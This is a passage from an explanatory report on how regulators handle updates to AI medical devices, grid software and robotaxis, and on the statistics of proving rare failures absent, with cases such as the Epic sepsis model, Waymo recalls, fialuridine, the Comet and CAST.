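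In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The figure there was 63%, and guessing would have scored 50%. The tool raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

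The tool's reliance on antibiotic orders explains part of the gap. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two sets of figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, a hospital wants warnings about patients who are ill, regardless of which billing codes it later assigns them.

The other problem is that a model can become less accurate without being changed, because its patients change. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched the alerts off because COVID-19 had altered its mix of patients and the same model was now raising too many false alarms. Slower declines are harder to notice, and *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture them, because nobody is required to report a gradual loss of accuracy.

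In 2022 Epic stopped using antibiotic orders as an input and advised hospitals to train the tool on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should make the tool fit each hospital better, but it also gives each hospital its own version, so findings from one hospital apply less well to the others. The FDA had not reviewed the original tool before hundreds of hospitals adopted it, so none of the three approaches in the table would have caught its faults.

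### Approving the changes in advance

In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a device together with a plan for changing it, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan is optional and has three parts.

The manufacturer first lists the changes it intends to make. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff recommend keeping the list short and limiting it to specific changes that the company can test. The company might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, allow scans from another type of scanner, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The list must state whether updates will be automatic and whether all hospitals will get the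 same ones.

The next part is a protocol for each change, which sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the score the new version must reach and how users will receive it. The last part assesses the risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. FDA staff review the plan along with the device. If they can't agree on the plan with the manufacturer, they may approve the device without it.

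Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer can make a listed change, follow the protocol and, if the new version passes, release it without asking the FDA again. The manufacturer must keep a record and should tell users what changed. In the FDA's example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers during an examination, and its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The company can release a retrained version that works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, but it needs a new submission to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't cover doses.

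If a company departs from its plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" (FDA, 2024), which can lead to seizure or a court order.

In Fibresolve's second version, the manufacturer, IMVARIA, used its plan to add a second neural network that considers age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. The protocol allowed sensitivity (the share of sick patients found) and specificity (the share of other patients correctly cleared) to fall by no more than ten percentage points. Both rose slightly. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one.

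Three extra patients are too few to show that the update is an improvement, but a ten-point loss in sensitivity is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Ten points is still a generous allowance. If each update could lower sensitivity that much, five updates could lower it by 50 points. The FDA guards against this by asking companies to compare updates with the unmodified device instead of the previous version, and IMVARIA did this.

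The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so a retest on them can't show how well the software works with newer scanners or treatments. A company that tested many candidate versions on the same 300 people could also choose one that happened to work well on them. IMVARIA's staff co-wrote the study, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated it.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. Use may be low partly because the FDA finalized its guidance only in December 2024.

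Another likely barrier is that a company has to know its changes in advance. A device maker can describe how it will retrain its own model on more scans, but it would struggle to describe a general-purpose model that another company hasn't built yet. If a hospital assistant runs on a frontier model, its maker would therefore probably need either a contract that keeps that model available or a new submission when the supplier retires it.

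The European Union is moving in the same direction as the FDA. Its AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined at the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would also add change control plans to the EU's medical device rules.

### What device recalls reveal about the first version

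A change control plan compares each update with the device that the FDA first authorized. If nobody tested that device properly, showing that an update matches it proves little. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a prospective trial in patients. One count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that almost no manufacturer has measured whether its device makes patients better off.

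*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

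The 43% figure counts recalls, and recalled devices averaged three each, so a few products with many recalls can strongly affect it. It also includes recently cleared devices, whose later faults had not had time to appear. The study's survival figures account for the recently cleared devices and also show that recalls were most common early on. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, roughly 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that. Many of these faults could evidently be found within months of ordinary use, so a trial of similar length might have found them before clearance.

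Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for those with it. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing those companies to launch quickly, but public companies may also sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear.

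A later study makes the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found recalls for 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The kind of product mattered more. Devices combining software with hardware had a 12.1% recall rate, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but it's unlikely to prevent two thirds of them, as the raw rates might suggest.

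### People in the control room

Grid operators rely more on having a person check the AI's recommendations than on approving the AI itself. NERC, which sets mandatory reliability rules for most of North America, requires grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. It doesn't certify AI models. AI can forecast demand, wind and sunshine, sort alarms or suggest how to relieve an overloaded line, but a certified operator remains responsible for the decision.

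Early uses of generative AI have been modest. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would pilot a program called Genie, which searches notices of planned outages for important details. Engineers had been scanning these notices by hand, sometimes hundreds at a time. The operator would consider automating more tasks only if the pilot went well.

NERC also regulates changes to control-room software, but mainly for security. Before updating the most important systems, an operator must test that the update doesn't weaken their cybersecurity controls. A new forecasting model could pass that test and still produce inaccurate forecasts of the next day's wind.

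Equipment that acts without waiting for a person faces a different kind of review. Some grids have automatic schemes that disconnect generators or customers within seconds when a major line fails. The owner must submit such a scheme to the regional reliability coordinator for review, which can take up to four months, before switching it on and again before changing how it works. The same rule would probably apply to an AI that took over this job, which would make replacing its model every ten weeks impractical.

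Human review can miss errors in forecasts before they affect the grid. Many US grid operators use software that recalculates every five minutes how much each power plant should produce and sends out the instructions electronically. An error in an AI's wind forecast can affect those instructions before anyone questions it. Operators keep spare capacity for ordinary forecast errors, but an update that made many forecasts wrong in the same direction could use it up. People may also stop checking an AI's suggestions closely after accepting many good ones.

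### Updating first and recalling later

US road vehicles get the least advance review. The federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards, which cover things like brakes and lights but don't test how well software drives in traffic. A robotaxi company can therefore update its driving software whenever it thinks the new version is ready. States can also require permits, and California's permits limit where and under what conditions a driverless car may operate.

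If the company finds a safety defect, it must report the defect to the federal regulator and fix it free of charge. A software repair can be finished before the public hears of the recall. In December 2023, two cars belonging to Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo finished updating its fleet by mid-January and announced the recall in February.

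A company that can send an update overnight still has to develop a fix first. Waymo later issued two safety recalls on the same day, and one of them still had no fix as of 30 November 2026 (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported that month, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

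The pause contained the problem quickly and with little disruption, because Waymo could bar all its cars from one type of road at once and still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But the regulator acted only after several cars had made the same mistake in real traffic, and a similar mistake at freeway speed could have killed someone before anybody intervened.

Frequent updates also make Waymo's strong crash record harder to interpret, because the company built it up over several years and many versions of the software. The record is good evidence about how the company develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about the newest version, which has driven only a small part of the miles in the record.

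## How much testing does it take to rule out a rare failure?

A software version that has driven a few million miles without hurting anyone may still be more dangerous than a human driver, and a drug can pass a large trial without any cases of the harm it later causes. A record with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, which anyone can work out with a little algebra, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

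### The rule of three

Suppose everyone who takes a drug has the same chance *p* of suffering a certain harm, independently of everyone else. The chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier a clean trial would have to be. Statisticians usually refuse to believe in luck of less than 5%, so they look for the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The exact solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies to small early trials. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

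*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above 3%, but the rate could still be 2%.

If a drug destroys the liver of one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients would produce 0.3 cases on average and have a 74% chance of producing none. With no cases, the company could correctly say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, but that limit is ten times the real risk. Among a million later users, about 100 would lose their livers, and the trial could not have ruled out a toll of nearly 1,000. The company would need 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

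A single liver failure may not reveal much about the drug either, because livers also fail for other reasons. If one person in 10,000 would suffer the harm without the drug and the drug doubles that risk, a trial needs roughly 340,000 patients, half of them on a placebo, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 3,000 patients are over 75, the clean result rules out only a risk above 1 in 100 for people of that age. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to estimate the frequency of some harms that doctors first report after approval, because nobody knows what share of cases doctors report. The official figure can then be well above the true one, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. In the liver example, it would be 1 in 1,000.

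### One failure in ten billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure at that rate is 10 / 10⁻⁹, or 10 billion hours. Engineers who ran one unit day and night would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 units, they would wait about 114 years. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system met the target.

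In practice, engineers fix the bugs they find during testing, so the software improves as they go. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating this improvement, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed the first few bugs, and each fix cut it by a factor of about four on average. At ten inputs a second, the target is about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would reach that target after removing 23 bugs.

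But they have to find a bug before they can remove it, and the last few bugs cause failures almost as rarely as the target allows. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. In each of the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The calculation is also optimistic, because it extends a trend seen in a handful of bugs across more than eleven powers of ten and assumes that no fix introduces a new bug.

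Levy and Perl favour a newer kind of extrapolation for neural networks. Their method makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On networks small enough for an exact count, the estimates came within 1% of the true probabilities. But a very rare failure lies far out in the tail, where a slight error in the curve's shape can change the estimate greatly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve. The method also covers only variations on the inputs that the testers chose.

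Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each is wrong once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. AI models trained on similar data may fail on the same inputs for a similar reason.

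Testing can reveal such a link between versions when failures are common, but usually not when they are rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would by chance. A test could run for a century without a joint failure, and the engineers might well conclude that the versions were independent.

### Systems that act once a day

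Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely make decisions. The testing needed depends on the number of decisions, so a computer may get through years of them in an afternoon. If a system acts once a day and each action takes a tenth of a second to test, meeting the same one-in-a-billion target takes about 417 million tests, or 1.3 years on one machine. For a system that acts once an hour, it would take 32 years. Splitting the daily system's tests between 100 machines would cut the time to five days.

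Some uses of AI are like this, such as drafting tomorrow's schedule for a region's power plants or planning a course of radiotherapy, which is done once per patient. Driving and controlling an aircraft or an inverter are very different, because they require many decisions a second, each of which affects the next. An AI agent that works on a task for days is also a poor fit, because an early mistake can change everything it does later.

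Butler and Finelli thought their figure was optimistic even for the slow systems. A system that acts rarely usually does more computing each time. If a model needs ten seconds per schedule, the test takes 132 years on one machine, though using more machines can shorten that. It is harder to know whether each answer is right. A grid simulator can check whether a schedule would overload a line, so hundreds of millions of automatic tests are conceivable, but no simulator can supply the true diagnosis for a scan. The makers of Fibresolve, the lung-scan software, compared its two versions on 300 patients, and even a perfect score would not rule out an error rate of 1%.

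### How much can other evidence add?

Regulators don't approve a product on its test record alone. They also know how the developers worked, how earlier products performed and what engineers found when they read the design. In their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how far such knowledge could make up for the limits of testing. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it as results come in.

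An assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally likely, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, should give the system a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of surviving a million more is about 0.1%. An assessor who is confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand must have been nearly that confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought the other evidence was useful but far too weak to justify such confidence.

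Later work, known as conservative Bayesian inference, puts a rough number on this. It needs only a limited statement of belief from the assessor and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a product has no dangerous fault and won't say anything about the other 10%. The worst case is a fault just rare enough to have a good chance of escaping the test. After *n* clean trials, the chance of failure on the next one is then at most about 0.04/*n*, compared with 1/*n* for an assessor with no prior opinion. So 90% confidence in the design lowers the limit as much as about 25 times more testing would, which is a lot for a medical device. But to claim a failure rate of one in a billion per hour after 1,000 clean hours, the assessor would have to be 99.9997% sure before the test began that the product had no dangerous fault.

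A deliberately high estimate of risk can also distort later decisions, so *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use everything one knows. If no deaths occur among 300 patients given a new drug, the upper limit on its risk of death is 1%. A doctor who treated that limit as the actual risk would prefer an old drug known to kill one patient in 500, although the new one may well be safer.

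Ordinary testing is enough when the reliability target is modest. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was allowed to fail once in 1,000 emergencies because a simpler system without software backed it up. The operator offered to demonstrate this reliability on a simulator. Doing so with 99% confidence requires 4,603 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure.

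If the software fails during the test, the engineers fix the fault and start again. Littlewood and Wright show that demanding another 4,603 emergencies each time can be too lenient. A program with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 emergencies has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so a company that kept trying would eventually pass without having fixed anything. Under their rule, the total number of emergencies must reach about 6,635 after one failure and 8,402 after two. Software that fails on its first emergency must therefore handle 6,634 more, while software that first fails on emergency 4,602 needs only another 2,033.

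The rule counts the company's successes from before each fix, so it assumes that the fix does no damage. That is reasonable for one corrected line of code but much less so for a retrained model. The warning about repeated attempts matters even more for AI, because a developer can produce a hundred candidate versions and run them all through an automated test.

### Miles and deaths

Human drivers set a hard standard for driverless cars because they have few fatal crashes per mile. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles it would take to compare the two. For human drivers, they used the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

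| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as humans' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below humans', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

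The first figure for deaths again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years for the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would need simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

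Ten years later, Waymo reports that its cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars were involved in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. The estimate for human drivers is also uncertain, but none of its uncertainties seems large enough to explain the gap.

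An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, though the effect was smaller. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests the result may not hold everywhere. Yet Austin is one of the better cities in Waymo's own figures, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the answer evidently depends on which crashes and miles one counts.

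Waymo's driving record is still too short to settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its serious category includes them, so the number should be between zero and about three. If it is zero, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, and three would raise it to 2.9, assuming one death per crash. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

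The national average isn't a very fair comparison either, because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. But if the cars are much safer than human drivers, it would take far fewer than 11 billion miles to show it. If they prevented four in five deaths, for example, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they were safer, by the same standard of proof.

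Meanwhile, serious injuries are quite a good surrogate endpoint for deaths, since many of the same kinds of crash cause both. Waymo adds that its cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk. It also reports that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The cars probably also kill fewer people per mile on these streets. The surrogate would fail if the software had a rare fault that tended to kill rather than injure, such as misreading a situation at freeway speed, and the record doesn't include freeway miles.

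Waymo also pools all its software versions in these figures, because separating them would weaken the statistics. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week that spring. A version that stayed in use for ten weeks, as a frontier model typically does, would drive 40 million miles. If nobody died, the upper limit on its death rate would be 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human average. Human drivers would have about eight serious-injury crashes in that distance, so ten weeks could still reveal a version that was no better than people at avoiding them.

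### Buying exposure with more units

At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo's fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, compared with 12.5 years for the imaginary fleet of 100 cars. Reaching 11 billion miles would take about 55 years, or five and a half with ten times as many cars. AI-run factories might one day make this much driving far cheaper. But Waymo was already carrying passengers when it collected these miles, and few companies could afford that much driving before they have customers.

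Copies of software are cheaper than cars, so it is easier to test many at once. A million simulated copies of Butler and Finelli's system would be expected to fail once in just over a year. But the simulator would have to produce the odd combination of events that causes the failure about as often as the real world does, and if the engineers knew what that combination was, they would probably have dealt with it already. The electricity meter in the first example could have run in a million homes without revealing its fault if none of them had a dimmer switch. For the reactor software, the operator and the regulator agreed that the simulated emergencies were realistic before they agreed on how many to run.

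Units also have to provide independent evidence. Ten thousand simulated cars driving through the same 50 situations test only 50 situations. Cars on real roads provide more independent evidence, but they still share software and sometimes streets. Two Waymos, for example, hit the same badly towed truck within minutes of each other. Both crashes came from the same gap in the software, so a formula that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence they provided.

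Running more units doesn't shorten latency, and the product must also stay the same while they run. Strictly, every update resets the count to zero, and a company that wants credit for earlier miles has to show that the update didn't affect what made those miles safe. This is easy to show for a new tyre, but for a retrained driving model it may take almost as much testing as the credit would save.

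## Which errors appear only after long or widespread use?

The rule of three assumes that a fault is equally likely at any point in a test and that units fail independently. Many serious errors break one of these assumptions. They appeared in drugs and machines that had passed weeks or years of testing, and in several cases a test ten times as large would also have missed them. These errors fall into five kinds: harm that takes time to appear, damage that builds up with use, early measurements that mislead, faults that matter only when many units act together, and changes in the people who use the product.

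### Delayed effects

Fialuridine was an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, a liver infection. None of the tests on mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks predicted its effects on people, according to *TGN1412*, a review of a different drug trial that went badly wrong. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 patients in the first human trials took the drug for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage.

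In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave fialuridine to 15 patients for much longer. In the thirteenth week, one of them went into hospital with liver failure. The NIH told the others to stop taking the drug, but six more became severely ill over the next few weeks, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). Five of the seven died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants.

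The drug blocks an enzyme that copies the DNA inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A liver cell can presumably keep working for weeks while its mitochondria deteriorate, which would explain both the delay and why stopping the drug came too late.

The danger appeared with longer treatment, and enrolling more patients would not have revealed it sooner. If the 67 earlier patients took the drug for three weeks on average, their total exposure was about 200 patient-weeks, slightly more than that of the 15 patients in 1993, who each took it for longer. Nearly half of the 15 became severely ill, so even ten patients would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the danger if they had taken the drug for thirteen weeks.

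Watching the earlier patients for longer might also have revealed the drug's toxicity. Four of the 67 died within six months, three of liver disease and one of an inflamed pancreas, and researchers later suspected the drug. At the time, hepatitis B could have explained the three liver deaths, since it can itself destroy the liver. The Institute of Medicine describes a man who took fialuridine for 28 days in the spring of 1992 and first noticed numbness in late September, five months after his last dose. A trial that stopped observing patients when treatment ended would have recorded him as unharmed.

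Some disputed that the deaths were unavoidable. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reports that an NIH panel blamed a new form of delayed toxicity, and the Institute of Medicine also concluded that the researchers could not have prevented the deaths. But the FDA had formally warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the drug's developer, Eli Lilly, didn't tell the FDA about a healthy volunteer's hospitalisation with liver damage until a month after the trial had stopped. It argued that a prompt report would probably have saved at least three lives. If so, Eli Lilly had an early warning that did not reach the NIH and the FDA in time.

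Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether its harm was delayed. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) describes the APPROVe trial, which recruited 2,587 people with a history of bowel polyps in 2000 and 2001 to test whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent new ones. The trial recorded 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, and the rate was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

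The first full account of these results, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. In 2006 the New England Journal of Medicine corrected the paper and deleted that claim because the authors had misdescribed a statistical test. The cardiologist Steven Nissen thought that newer data showed the extra risk appearing after four to six months, according to HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study*. More patients taking rofecoxib (32%) than placebo (25%) also dropped out because of side effects, which may have biased the estimates.

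Other evidence also suggests that the risk began early. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a pooled analysis of earlier trials, in which the relative risk of a heart attack did not depend significantly on how long the trial lasted. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports that John Baron and colleagues, in the final analysis of APPROVe, thought the numbers were too small to show when the risk began but were compatible with an early increase.

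When the risk began determines whether a larger trial could have detected it sooner. If rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk from the first day, a trial would need about 74 events for an 80% chance of detecting it. At APPROVe's event rates, 13,000 patients would have that many events in six months (about 6,500 patient-years). If the risk began only after 18 months, a trial of any size would have found nothing before then. The risk probably began early, and APPROVe was too small to show it at first. In its first 18 months, the trial had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a near-doubling, so an immediate risk could easily have looked delayed.

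### Accumulated damage

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. Each flight stretched the metal skin of its pressurised cabin and then let it relax. De Havilland planned for a life of about 10,000 flights. In 1953, as engineers became more worried about metal fatigue, the company repeatedly pressurised a 26-foot section from the front of a cabin. The section cracked after 18,000 cycles. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the fleet seemed to have an ample margin.

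On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee investigated. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and recommended many modifications. De Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. Services resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later another Comet crashed near Naples, after only 900 pressurised flights.

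Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and it split at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated ones. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains why de Havilland's section had probably lasted so much longer. Before the fatigue test, the company had loaded the section to as much as twice its working pressure to check its strength. This permanently stretched the metal around the window corners, where the stress was highest, which reduced the stress there in later cycles and made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service.

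More aircraft flying at once would not have revealed the weakness much sooner, because fatigue depends on how much each aircraft has flown, not on the fleet's total. By April 1954 Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours between them, but ten aircraft with 300 flights each reveal little about what happens on flight 3,000. Testing more cabins in rigs would have helped. The inquiry's experts expected the lives of nominally identical cabins to vary by at least nine to one at such high stress, so nobody could tell whether a single specimen was weak or strong. Several untouched cabins would have shown some of that variation, and a rig could have simulated years of flights in weeks.

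The inquiry did not blame de Havilland. Until about mid-1952, engineers generally believed that a cabin strong enough to survive twice its working pressure was also safe from fatigue. De Havilland's tests went beyond the official requirements, but those requirements were wrong. Today, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the fatigue-test airframe. This rule addresses part of the problem, but it still depends on that airframe being representative.

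Software can fail after long use even though nothing wears out. In 2015 the FAA (2015) ordered airlines to switch off the Boeing 787's electrical power at regular intervals. A counter in the software of its generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the units would then all go into a failsafe mode. The aircraft would lose all its alternating current, which could cause the crew to lose control. The figure fits a counter that records hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit number, whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1:

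2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) = 248.6 days

The minimum 300 hours of reliability flying for a new type of turbine engine would take less than 13 days if flown without a break. Testing more aircraft would not have revealed the loss of power any sooner. A thousand 787s kept under power for 247 days would have accumulated nearly six million hours without this failure. Engineers using the rule of three could then have put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in two million hours, but every aircraft would have lost power within about a day.

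The 787 has four of these control units, but the spares gave no protection if an airline switched on all four together, because they ran the same counter and would fail at the same time. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* reports that this common-mode failure could occur in any phase of flight. Boeing itself found the fault. In 2018 the FAA replaced the regular power-downs with a requirement to install new software.

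An engineer who suspected the fault could set the counter near its limit and see the result within minutes, so finding it takes 248 days only if nobody thinks to check. Testers can't speed up changes in a patient's liver in the same way.

### Misleading surrogates

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, and a heart monitor could show within days that the beats had decreased. Nobody knew whether the drugs helped patients live longer. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to test this in patients whose irregular beats caused few or no symptoms (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

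CAST's researchers first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned only those patients in whom it worked to receive the drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded by the surrogate endpoint in everyone who entered the main trial. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). Pratt and Moye report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that, in the interim results, deaths from irregular heart rhythms were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. They call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of such a death to begin with.

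The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and eventually stopped that trial too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that moricizine had caused too many deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and was unlikely to help patients later.

This harm did not take long to develop. A larger trial would have revealed it sooner, provided that it counted deaths and had a placebo group. If the extra risk from encainide and flecainide was constant, about 40 deaths would have given an 80% chance of detecting it, and a trial of 15,000 patients would have recorded that many in about two weeks. But a trial that measured only extra heartbeats would have made the drugs look very effective, even with a million patients.

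Doctors probably wouldn't have discovered the problem through ordinary use either. A doctor with 20 such patients could expect one or two deaths in ten months if they took one of the drugs, and a little under one if they didn't, so nobody could have spotted the difference in a single practice. Many of the deaths would also have looked like the kind the drug was meant to prevent.

### Interaction among many units

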